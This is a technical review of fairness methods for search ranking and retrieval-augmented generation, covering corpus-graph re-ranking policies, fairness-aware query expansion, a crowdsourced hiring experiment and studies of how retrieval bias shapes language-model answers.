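*Adaptive Re-Ranking with a Corpus Graph* (2022) introduced graph-based adaptive re-ranking, which looks near the documents the re-ranker has already scored for others that the initial retrieval missed. It needs a corpus graph, which links each document to the ones most similar to it. Linking every pair of articles in the TREC collection would take about 21 trillion links, so the graph keeps only a few per document. Jänich used 16 links per document, chosen by comparing dense embeddings.

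The search then has four steps:

1. BM25 retrieves a pool, and the re-ranker scores the first batch from the top of it.
2. The system looks up the neighbours of each scored document. Neighbours that are not already in the pool or the final ranking go onto a waiting list, called the frontier, and temporarily inherit the score of the document that led to them.
3. The re-ranker scores a batch from the top of the frontier, and the neighbours of those documents join the frontier too.
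4. The system alternates between the pool and the frontier until the re-ranker has scored a fixed number of documents.

The final list ranks all the scored documents by their new scores. According to *Generative Relevance Feedback and Convergence of Adaptive Re-Ranking* (2024), the number of neighbours per document doesn't affect search speed. It doesn't change the re-ranker's workload either. But if the re-ranker scores 100 documents and about half come from the graph, it never scores roughly the lower half of BM25's top 100.

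Jänich tested the method on the TREC queries from 2021 and 2022, with MonoT5 and a cross-encoder based on the language model ELECTRA as re-rankers. The tests covered seven attributes, and the target for each group was an equal share of exposure. Jänich's AWRF also subtracts the square root of the divergence used by the TREC track, so its scores aren't comparable with the track's.

Adding the graph made exposure less equal for all seven attributes with ELECTRA and for six of seven with MonoT5. For the first letter of the title, AWRF fell from 0.7756 to 0.7361 with ELECTRA and from 0.7565 to 0.7102 with MonoT5. The exception was the number of languages, for which AWRF with MonoT5 rose by only 0.001.

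The graph did little to improve relevance either. On the 2022 queries, nDCG rose from 0.580 to 0.583 with ELECTRA and fell from 0.596 to 0.577 with MonoT5. This may be because the TREC queries have so many relevant articles that BM25's pool probably contains enough of them overall, even if it has few from a particular group.

### Why neighbours repeat the skew

Jänich looked up the neighbours of every relevant article and found that, for most attributes, the majority of neighbours belonged to the same group as the article. In the sailing example, even the first letters would often match, since boats from one maker usually share its name.

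Neighbours of the top-scored documents replace candidates from further down BM25's list, which can make the set of scored documents less balanced. Suppose 80% of the top-scored documents are from group A, and 90% of every document's neighbours belong to its own group. Then 74% of the neighbours are from A. This is slightly less than 80%, so links within a group don't create a skew by themselves. But if only 60% of the candidates these neighbours replace were from A, the exchange raises A's share. The order of the frontier adds to this, because neighbours of the highest-scoring documents are scored first.

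### Six fairness policies

Jänich proposed six changes to the method. They affect only which documents the re-ranker scores. None alters those scores or rearranges the final list.

1. **Other groups only.** When building the graph, link each document only to similar documents from other groups.
2. **Graph quota.** Give each group an equal share of a document's links, and pass on any places that a group can't fill.
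3. **Same group removed.** Keep the original graph, but ignore neighbours from the document's own group during the search.
4. **Equal neighbours.** Take the same number of neighbours from each group. If one of three groups has only two neighbours available, take two from each.
5. **Balanced batches.** Fill each batch with the best documents from every group, both from BM25's pool and from the frontier.
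6. **Balanced batches, earliest first.** Do the same, but go through the frontier in the order in which neighbours joined it.

These are the AWRF scores with ELECTRA:

| | First letter | Article age | Popularity | Topic period | Languages | Continent (2022) | Region (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.776 | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.684 | 0.508 | 0.507 |
| Standard graph | 0.736 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.540 | 0.663 | 0.487 | 0.499 |
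| 1. Other groups only | 0.775 | 0.687 | 0.712 | 0.582 | 0.702 | 0.513 | 0.534 |
| 2. Graph quota | 0.784 | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.600 | 0.711 | 0.492 | 0.510 |
| 3. Same group removed | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.709 | 0.575 | 0.711 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| 4. Equal neighbours | 0.779 | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.509 | 0.539 |
| 5. Balanced batches | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.740 | 0.609 | 0.729 | 0.488 | 0.514 |
| 6. Earliest first | 0.798 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.605 | 0.729 | 0.488 | 0.510 |

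The score of 0.708 for topic period under the fourth policy is probably a copying error. It matches that policy's score for article age to four decimal places and is far above every other score in its column.

Jänich considers the sixth policy the best overall. With both re-rankers, it was significantly fairer than the search without a graph on five of the seven attributes. The largest gain was 13% over the standard graph, for article age. For the same attribute, the gain over the search without a graph was 9%.

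It significantly improved every attribute except the two geographic ones, which are the closest to a demographic group. On continents, its score was lower than without a graph. The fifth policy with ELECTRA and the second with MonoT5 were significantly less fair on continents than using no graph. In the 2021 data, only the fourth policy significantly improved the region score with both re-rankers, from 0.507 to 0.539 with ELECTRA and from 0.496 to 0.557 with MonoT5.

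If the re-ranker scores the article on the Indonesian boat highly, the first and third policies don't use its links to other Indonesian articles, which are the ones the pool lacks. These policies can help only when most high-scoring documents come from over-represented groups, as may have happened with continents under the first policy.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of balanced batches comes from the graph, because the last two policies reach further down BM25's own list to find documents from every group, much as a separate cutoff would. Jänich did not test balanced batches without the graph. That approach would be simpler to run and might work nearly as well.

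Relevance hardly suffered. The system ran separately for each attribute, so each policy has a range of nDCG scores on the 2022 queries:

| | ELECTRA | MonoT5 |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Standard graph | 0.583 | 0.577 |
| 1. Other groups only | 0.569–0.599 | 0.576–0.601 |
| 2. Graph quota | 0.574–0.592 | 0.580–0.594 |
| 3. Same group removed | 0.578–0.603 | 0.580–0.598 |
| 4. Equal neighbours | 0.572–0.611 | 0.569–0.612 |
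| 5. Balanced batches | 0.579–0.590 | 0.563–0.597 |
| 6. Earliest first | 0.574–0.611 | 0.572–0.631 |

On the 2021 queries, nDCG stayed within about 0.013 of its value for the search without a graph. Jänich's equivalence tests add little to these figures because, with their margin of 0.1, a drop from 0.58 to just above 0.48 could count as no change.

### What equal exposure assumes

Jänich's target gives every group the same share of exposure, regardless of how many relevant articles or people the group has. For continents, this means that a search about sailing should give Antarctica as much exposure as Asia, and that articles with no known location should get the same share as each continent. The TREC target that Samuel and colleagues use for region takes into account both the number of relevant articles and the number of people.

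With seven groups, each should get 14.3% of the exposure. In a top 100, the first five places together get only 14.1%, so every group needs at least six articles. For many queries, there may not be six relevant articles about Antarctica. A list that gives Antarctica no exposure and divides it equally among the other six groups has an AWRF of only 0.73 with base-2 logarithms. The low scores for geography may therefore partly reflect a target that no good set of results could meet.

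Equal shares also depend on how one draws the groups. In the 2022 data, Jänich merged North, Central and South America and the Caribbean into one group, with a target of 14%. The 2021 data splits the Americas into two of its eight groups, so their combined target is 25%.

Equal exposure makes more sense when there are few groups, each has plenty of relevant documents, and there is a reason to treat them alike. Before adopting one of these policies, a team should recalculate the results with its own target.

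### Expanding the query

Another way to find missing documents is to add words to the query and search again. The first of Jänich's three query-based methods, ColBERT-FairPRF, takes the additions from the initial results. It builds on ColBERT, a dense retriever that stores an embedding for each token of a document. For each query token, ColBERT finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up the similarities.

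An existing extension, ColBERT-PRF, assumes that the top three results are relevant, sorts their token embeddings into 24 clusters and adds ten representative embeddings to the query. If most of the top results are American, the additions will be too. Jänich's version repeats the procedure for each group, using that group's three best results. If $q_i$ are the embeddings of the original query, $x_{g,m}$ are those added for group $g$, and $d_j$ are those of the document, the score is

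$$s(d) = \sum_i \max_j\, q_i \cdot d_j \;+\; \beta \sum_g \sum_m \max_j\, x_{g,m} \cdot d_j,$$

where $\beta$ controls the influence of the additions.

For a query about disco music, the tokens added for North America included "bronx" and "york", and those for Latin America included "reggae". Others had no clear connection, such as "honda" and "resignation" for Asia. The method also needs at least one result from a group before it can add tokens for that group, so it can't help a group that the first search missed completely.

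AWRF improved significantly on six of the seven attributes but fell for popularity. In the 2021 data, the method gave the most equal exposure across regions for 44 of 48 queries. However, its nDCG on those queries was 0.249, compared with 0.278 for ordinary ColBERT and 0.250 for ColBERT-PRF. The loss therefore seems to come from expanding the query rather than from expanding it for each group.

The second method, FGQE, can help a group with no initial results because it gets the new words from a language model. It has four steps:

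1. Search with BM25 and find the three groups with the least exposure.
2. Ask a language model for words about the query that relate to these groups.
3. Add the ten most frequent words in the answer to the query.
4. Search again with BM25.

For the query "Fishes", the three groups were Oceania, Antarctica and Africa, and the new words included "oceania", "antarctic", "african", "marine" and "freshwater". If an article about a Fijian reef fish never mentions Oceania, that word would not help retrieve it. With GPT-4o, asking for entities, which could produce more specific names, gave the highest AWRF on both sets of queries.

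Jänich tried four kinds of prompt with GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and all 12 combinations significantly improved AWRF on both sets. Relevance depended more on the model. GPT-4o usually raised nDCG compared with BM25 alone, while Flan-T5 usually lowered it. The additions probably worked because they named the groups, since AWRF barely changed when Samuel and colleagues rewrote the queries as sentences. Jänich tested FGQE only on geography, because a language model can't suggest useful words for groups such as unpopular articles.

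### Scoring documents by the queries they answer

The third method, QSEE, generates queries but doesn't use them to retrieve new documents, so it can't add any that the pool lacks. It picks the group with the least exposure and generates 20 queries for each of the group's retrieved documents that the document might answer. If the re-ranker rates one of these queries as a better match for the user's query than the document itself, the document's score goes up.

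Jänich tried replacing the old score with the new one, averaging the two, and a weighted version. The weighted version worked best. For an original score $r$ and a best generated-query score $s_{\max}$, it uses

$$r' = \frac{r + \gamma\, s_{\max}}{2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{target exposure}}{\text{actual exposure}}.$$

For a query about Catholicism, the article "Catholic Church in Germany" scored −6.57 and ranked 945th. One of its generated queries, "who is the catholic bishop of Germany?", scored −0.16. The article's new score of −3.33 moved it up to 33rd.

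These numbers don't fit the formula. An under-exposed group should have a $\gamma$ above 1, but the example implies about 0.6. ELECTRA's scores can also be negative, and multiplying a negative $s_{\max}$ by a larger $\gamma$ lowers the result, so the most under-exposed groups would get the smallest boost. The code may use the inverse ratio, which is worth checking before reusing the method.

The weighted version raised AWRF on all seven attributes and left nDCG within 0.015 of the original pipeline. The AWRF gains were significant on every attribute except the 2021 regions, where the increase was only 0.002.

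### Comparing the methods

Jänich compared the best version of each method, using the sixth policy for the graph method. QSEE had the highest AWRF for first letter, popularity and languages. The graph policy was best for article age, topic period and region, and FGQE was best for continent. Jänich concludes that QSEE gives the largest fairness gains and that the graph policy best balances fairness and relevance.

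These rankings are hard to interpret because the methods start from different systems. ColBERT-FairPRF has the highest nDCG on the 2022 queries mainly because ColBERT already did better than the other starting points. It is more informative to compare each method with its own starting point. The table does this for the two geographic attributes, and also includes the fourth graph policy, which did better on region:

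| | Starting point | AWRF, continent | nDCG, 2022 | AWRF, region | nDCG, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, earliest first | BM25 + ELECTRA | 0.508 → 0.488 | 0.580 → 0.583 | 0.507 → 0.510 | 0.332 → 0.333 |
| Graph, equal neighbours | BM25 + ELECTRA | 0.508 → 0.509 | 0.580 → 0.587 | 0.507 → 0.539 | 0.332 → 0.335 |
| QSEE, weighted | BM25 + ELECTRA | 0.508 → 0.529 | 0.580 → 0.582 | 0.507 → 0.509 | 0.332 → 0.334 |
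| ColBERT-FairPRF | ColBERT | 0.485 → 0.516 | 0.641 → 0.657 | 0.480 → 0.507 | 0.278 → 0.249 |
| FGQE, entities | BM25 | 0.503 → 0.542 | 0.523 → 0.542 | 0.485 → 0.508 | 0.174 → 0.208 |

Only the two methods that expand the query improved both geographic scores by more than 0.02. FGQE also improved relevance on both sets of queries, although its nDCG and AWRF for 2022 are both given as 0.5419, so one of them may be a copying error. FGQE is easier to add to an existing system than ColBERT-FairPRF, which needs a large index of token embeddings.

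However, FGQE's scores are for BM25's second list, with no re-ranker after it. A re-ranker that gets only the original query might push the new articles back down. Jänich did not report group recall for any of the methods, so the results don't show how many relevant articles from under-represented groups the wider searches found.

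## Whether a fairer ranking leads to fairer outcomes

Exposure matters mainly because of what it can lead to, such as a job or a mention in an answer. LinkedIn's live test of DetGreedy didn't measure whether women received more messages, so it didn't show whether a fairer ranking led to fairer outcomes. The effect may depend on whether the ranking goes to a person who chooses from the list or to a language model that writes an answer from the top documents.

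### Employers choosing from a ranked list

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to act as employers. The candidates were real workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers for odd jobs, but their names were replaced. Each participant saw three lists of candidates, one for moving assistance, one for event staffing and one for shopping, and picked four people from each in order of preference. Each list had seven men and three women.

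Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, some a random order and some an order from DetGreedy. The target for women was 42%, their share of TaskRabbit's workers. The DetGreedy lists put the women second, fourth and sixth, which gave them 31% of the exposure, compared with 20% to 23% in TaskRabbit's order. DetGreedy's published rule would make a weaker correction, putting them third, fifth and eighth for the same target.

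The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women, who made up 30% of the candidates:

| | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
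| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

Fair ranking improved women's outcomes, mostly for the first choice. Shuffling the list produced between half and two thirds of that gain, so TaskRabbit's order caused much of the original disadvantage. Even with DetGreedy, women's share of the choices stayed close to their share of the list and well below the 42% target.

The size of the gain also depended on the candidates' profiles. These are averages over the three jobs, from TaskRabbit's order to DetGreedy's:

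| Candidates | Women's share of first choices | Women's share of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Men had completed far more tasks | 5% → 14% | 18% → 22% |
| Women had slightly better profiles | 36% → 56% | 46% → 47% |
| Almost nobody had experience | 5% → 14% | 18% → 24% |

Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works best when the two groups have similar profiles, as in the last row, and does little when employers already choose women at equal rates, as in the middle row. That fits the figures for all four choices, but for the first choice the middle group gained most. The strongest woman in that group had completed more tasks than anyone else on the list, but TaskRabbit ranked her sixth. Most employers probably included her among their four picks anyway, and moving her to second place made her more likely to be picked first, which matters more when an employer hires only one person.

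The researchers also swapped the genders, so that three men had the profiles and positions of the three women. With DetGreedy, these men got 30.9% of all choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women. For event staffing and shopping, the women beat the men by 4 to 5 points. The same rule led to different outcomes because employers' preferences varied with the job.

Some participants had fairness rules of their own. In about 12% of a sample of 100 longer comments, participants said they had tried to balance the genders. Some said they had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. Most participants said they had not considered gender at all.

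The participants were not making real hiring decisions. Fitting all ten candidates on one page probably weakened the effect of rank, while telling participants that the ranking drew on full résumés they could not see probably strengthened it. Every list also contained three women, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the first stage leaves women out.

### Language models that answer from a ranking

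Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a language model, called the generator, to the end of a search system. The re-ranker selects a few documents from the candidate pool, the system puts them in a prompt with the user's question, and the generator writes an answer. Users often read only the answer, in which case a document's position matters only if it affects what the generator writes.

Retrieval can make a cautious model more biased. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that retrieval makes replies such as "I do not know" rarer and biased answers more likely. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 220 questions about occupations. One question asked for a philosopher whose work had impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the options. Both were right, but the model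 had to choose one.

Without retrieval, Mistral 7B refused every question and Gemma 2 9B refused 97%. With one retrieved document, Mistral refused 1% and Gemma 15%. Llama 3.1 8B never refused. Without retrieval, it chose men 7 percentage points more often than women, but with one retrieved document the gap grew to 80 points. The retriever had amplified the collection's 49-point gap to 80 points in its top documents, and the generator reproduced that gap in its answers.

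### Answers that follow the documents

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how strongly answers follow the retrieved documents. They apply Rank Bias to both documents and answers, on a scale from −1 if all of them favour men to 1 if all of them favour women. They model the bias of the answers as

$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon,$$

where $E$ is the bias of the retrieved documents, $L$ is the generator's bias without retrieval, $s$ is its sensitivity to the documents, and $\varepsilon$ covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents.

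To vary $E$, they fine-tuned a small dense retriever to prefer documents about women, and a second set of retrievers to prefer conservative views. They made 60 versions for each task, chose 20 that covered the full range of bias, and combined each with six generators. Every system retrieved one document per question. The answers' bias rose almost linearly with the documents' bias.

A neutral retriever did not usually produce neutral answers. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 405B had a gender bias of −0.57, and its answers became balanced only when the retriever had a bias of 0.32 towards women. If every document is about either a man or a woman, a bias of 0.32 means that about two in three are about women. The retriever bias needed for balanced answers also varied by generator and topic. For political questions, it was 0.04 for Llama 405B and 0.53 for Mistral.

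The fine-tuned retrievers that balanced the gender answers found relevant documents about as well as the original one, but for political questions, some were noticeably worse. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot identify the right retriever without testing it on similar questions with a similar generator. If the generator is strongly biased and little influenced by the documents, there may be no retriever that can balance the answers.

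Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *ReFaRAG* (2026), replaced the fine-tuning with a re-ranking rule. They divide the collection by group, retrieve the best document from each part, and choose between the two at random. If the first group's document has probability $m$, the expected bias of the documents is

$$E = m - (1-m) = 2m-1.$$

Without any training, a probability of 0.66 therefore gives the bias of 0.32 that Llama 405B needed. On 200 political questions, all four generators again showed a roughly linear relationship. The method needs a group label for every document and enough relevant documents in each part of the collection.

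Most RAG systems use several documents, so the later paper by the same team gives each position its own weight:

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L + \varepsilon.$$

Here $E_p$ is the average bias of the documents in position $p$, and $w_p$ is how strongly the generator responds to that position. The researchers estimated the weights by running each generator on many combinations of biases. Llama depended most on the first documents in both tasks, while Qwen gave more weight to later ones for gender. The usual logarithmic weights, which describe human attention, may therefore be wrong for a generator.

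Their algorithm, FARO, uses these weights to choose the most relevant documents whose predicted answer bias is between −0.1 and 0.1. For question $q$, it gives document $i$ in position $p$ the value

$$\text{Rel}_{q,i} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_{q,i},$$

where $\text{Rel}_{q,i}$ is the document's relevance, $a_{q,i}$ is 1 or −1 depending on its group, $|Q|$ is the number of questions, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction. FARO finds the best arrangement for each question at 81 values of $\mu$, then keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

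When the researchers ran the generators on the selected documents, the measured bias was within the limit in 17 of 24 tests. With five documents, Llama's gender bias fell from −0.66 to −0.13, just outside the limit. Correcting gender bias usually reduced relevance more than correcting political bias, because the pools of 20 contained fewer documents about women. Refusals count as zero bias, so a generator that refused every question would get a perfect score. Before any correction, Gemma refused over half of the gender questions when given five documents.

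*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) compared four ways of choosing five documents from a pool of 50. The collection had 2,400 Wikipedia biographies of women and 2,400 of men. Tikoo asked GPT-4o-mini to name role models or influential people in a field, using only people in the documents and giving a citation for each.

The standard method ranked by relevance. The stochastic method drew documents at random, with better odds for relevant ones. "Forced exposure" aimed for equal numbers of women and men, while the "representative" method adjusted the odds after each draw to give women half of the exposure. Each method had 80 trials:

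| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The answers broadly followed the ranking, and Tikoo concludes that retrieval is the main source of the bias. But the answers followed the ranking less closely as women's exposure rose. With the representative method, exposure was 2 points from equality, while citations were 13 points from it. Utility, which measures how many of the people named had a correct citation to the documents, dropped by about 25 points.

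Equal numbers did not produce equal exposure either. Two women ranked fourth and fifth out of five get 28% of the exposure, close to the 29% that women got with the forced method.

### Disparities that cancel across topics

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a much weaker link between ranking and answers. Their questions name a man and a woman who are both correct answers, and offer five replies: either person alone, both, neither, or not enough information. The right reply is always "both". The group disparity for topic $t$ is

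$$GD_t = P_t(\text{man only}) - P_t(\text{woman only}),$$

so a positive value means that the system favours men. This is the same kind of score as the one Kim and colleagues use, with the sign reversed.

The average over topics can be close to zero even if none of the topics is fair. If one topic favours men by 3 points and another favours women by 3 points, the average is zero. Park and colleagues therefore ignore the signs and take the mean absolute disparity over the $T$ topics:

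$$\overline{|GD|} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|GD_t|.$$

The tests used RoMQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, and questions made from the 2022 TREC data. A dense retriever found 30 documents, a cross-encoder chose five, and Llama 3 8B answered. On RoMQA, the system named only the man in 9.3% of replies and only the woman in 9.2%. These nearly equal totals combine four topics on which the system favoured men and five on which it favoured women. The mean absolute disparity over the nine topics was 1.69 percentage points.

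On TREC, disparities cancelled out less across topics because six of the nine topics favoured men. The mean absolute disparity was 0.0156, and the ordinary mean was 0.0122.

Which gender the answers favoured often depended little on whose articles reached the top five. On eight of the nine RoMQA topics, the woman's article was more likely than the man's to reach the top five, but the system still favoured men on four topics. In the TREC questions on former countries, the woman's article was in the top five 92% of the time and the man's 81%, yet the answers slightly favoured men.

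### A re-ranker for each topic

Because the documents' gender did not predict the answers well, Park and colleagues trained the re-ranker on the generator's replies. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the disparity for each topic on validation data, to see which gender needs a correction.
2. Give the generator the question with one retrieved document at a time, and sample five replies for each document.
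3. Make pairs of documents for the same question. In each pair, prefer the one that more often led the generator to name only the person from the disadvantaged group.
4. Train a separate version of the re-ranker for each topic to score the preferred documents higher.
5. Choose the training settings that bring the topic's disparity closest to zero on validation data without lowering accuracy by more than half a point.

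Suppose the system favours men in questions about actors. If one document leads the generator to name only the woman in four of five replies, and another leads it to name only the man in all five, the first is the preferred document in training. For a topic where the system favours women, the preference would be reversed. This requires gender labels for the two people in the question but not for the documents.

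For a preferred document $d^+$ and a rejected one $d^-$, the training loss has the form

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(d^+)-s(d^-)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{d\in\{d^+,d^-\}}\bigl(s(d)-s_0(d)\bigr)^2,$$

where $s$ is the new score, $s_0$ is the original one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard way to learn from comparisons. The second keeps the scores near their original values. Without it, the mean absolute disparity on RoMQA fell only to 0.0142.

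The researchers trained every re-ranker on RoMQA questions, then tested them on both datasets. For TREC, they measured the direction of each correction again. These are the results for each topic, before and after training:

| Topic | RoMQA | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +0.0211 → +0.0165 | +0.0385 → +0.0074 |
| Computer science | −0.0072 → +0.0043 | +0.0002 → −0.0005 |
| Former countries | −0.0121 → +0.0041 | +0.0083 → −0.0076 |
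| Human rights | −0.0356 → +0.0104 | −0.0073 → −0.0075 |
| Literature | +0.0024 → +0.0010 | −0.0031 → −0.0029 |
| Medicine | +0.0046 → +0.0058 | +0.0343 → +0.0226 |
| Netherlands | +0.0194 → −0.0051 | −0.0049 → +0.0018 |
| Sociology | −0.0092 → −0.0019 | +0.0396 → +0.0326 |
| Southeast Asia | −0.0409 → −0.0255 | +0.0043 → +0.0023 |
| Mean absolute disparity | 0.0169 → 0.0083 | 0.0156 → 0.0094 |

The mean absolute disparity fell by 51% on RoMQA and 40% on TREC with no loss of accuracy, but these reductions were only 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. On RoMQA, the generator failed to answer "both" 45% of the time before and after training, so most of its errors remained.

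About half of the RoMQA improvement came from the topics of human rights and Southeast Asia, which together had 36 of the 961 questions. On TREC, each topic had a single question, combined with many pairs of people. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to say how well the gains would carry over to new questions on the same topics.

The researchers also started with 16 topics that had enough data, but dropped seven because the direction of the disparity differed between the validation and test data. A live system would have the same difficulty deciding which way to correct such topics, and it would have to identify each query's topic before choosing a re-ranker.

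The direction of the disparity for a topic also depends on the dataset and the generator. Only three of the nine topics favoured the same gender on both datasets. With Llama 3 70B as the generator, all nine RoMQA topics favoured women, including actors and filmmakers, which had favoured men with the smaller model. A team that changes its generator would therefore have to measure the directions again. Training re-rankers for the larger model reduced the mean absolute disparity from 0.0302 to 0.0202.

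### Gender balancing and shared corrections

Park and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives:

| System | Disparity, RoMQA | Accuracy, RoMQA | Disparity, TREC | Accuracy, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original re-ranker | 0.0169 | 55.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Gender-balanced top five | 0.0193 | 55.4% | 0.0112 | 92.1% |
| One fine-tuned retriever | 0.0162 | 54.3% | 0.0143 | 89.9% |
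| A fine-tuned retriever for each topic | 0.0118 | 54.8% | 0.0104 | 90.2% |
| One re-ranker trained on all topics | 0.0175 | 55.5% | 0.0135 | 90.1% |
| A re-ranker for each topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 0.0094 | 90.2% |

Balancing the genders in the top five, with a rule based on the LinkedIn algorithms, made outcomes less fair on RoMQA and fairer on TREC. The difference is probably because every document in the RoMQA collection is about a person, so the rule could only replace one biography with another, often of someone the question didn't mention. Extra biographies of unrelated women do not help the generator decide whether the woman in the question is a correct answer.

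On TREC, 32% of the top-five places originally held articles that were not about a person. The rule could replace these articles with biographies, which were probably more useful to the generator. The rise in accuracy supports this explanation. If it is right, replacing them with biographies regardless of gender might also have reduced the disparity, but the researchers did not test that.

The single re-ranker failed on RoMQA because some topics needed correcting towards men and others towards women. Its training pairs had the right direction for each topic, but it moved most topics towards men, which five of the nine needed. On TREC, it moved most topics towards women, which six of the nine needed, so the mean absolute disparity fell a little. But all three topics that already favoured women got worse.

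Choosing which gender to favour for each topic therefore matters most when the right choice differs between topics. In another test on TREC, Park and colleagues kept a separate re-ranker for each topic but trained all of them to favour women. The disparity fell to 0.0102, almost as low as the 0.0094 they reached when each re-ranker favoured the right gender for its topic.

### Why the studies disagree

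Tikoo found that answers closely followed exposure, whereas Park and colleagues found that retrieval often failed to predict even which gender the answers would favour. The two tasks give the documents very different roles:

| Study | Where the possible answers come from | Can the answer include both groups? | Documents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikoo | The retrieved documents | Yes, up to five people | 5 |
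| Kim and colleagues, gender test | The documents or the model's own knowledge | No | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two options in the question | No | 1 to 5 |
| Park and colleagues | Two people in the question | Yes, and this is the right answer | 5 |

In the first task, the generator can name only people in the documents, so a woman whose biography is missing cannot appear in the answer. With five documents and room for five names, the generator can list everyone, and the gender mix of the answer will then match that of the documents.

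In Park and colleagues' task, the question contains both names, and the retriever and re-ranker use them to search. On RoMQA, each person's article was in the top five at least 85% of the time. This left little inequality in retrieval to correct, so the remaining disparity depended more on how the generator used the documents.

The option to answer "both" probably also explains much of the difference in scale, because without it even a slight preference becomes an answer for one side. With five documents, Zhao and colleagues measured a gap of 66 points for Llama 3.1 8B, about 40 times the mean disparity that Park and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. The models and questions also differed between the two studies.

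The studies also differ in how much exposure varied. Tikoo's four methods gave women between 9% and 52% of the exposure, a range wide enough to show a strong relationship. On RoMQA, men's and women's chances of reaching the top five never differed by more than 3 points, so other influences could easily outweigh that difference. Large changes in exposure may therefore shift the answers in both tasks, even though small differences do not predict them. Tikoo also averages its results over all topics, which could hide opposite disparities like those on RoMQA.

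Exposure is a reasonable guide to the outcome when a system recommends people from the documents it finds, although evaluators still need to count the names it recommends. It is a much weaker guide when the system compares people named in the question, and evaluators have to check those answers topic by topic.

Whether to change the retriever or the re-ranker depends on where the disparity arises. Park and colleagues prefer to change the re-ranker because fine-tuning a retriever can make it miss relevant documents. In their tests, a separate retriever for each topic reduced the disparity by about a third on both datasets, less than their re-rankers did. But they trained those retrievers on the gender of the documents and the re-rankers on the generator's replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the component. Their pools also usually contained both people's articles. If the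 pool lacks one group's documents, a retriever like those Kim and colleagues trained could add them.
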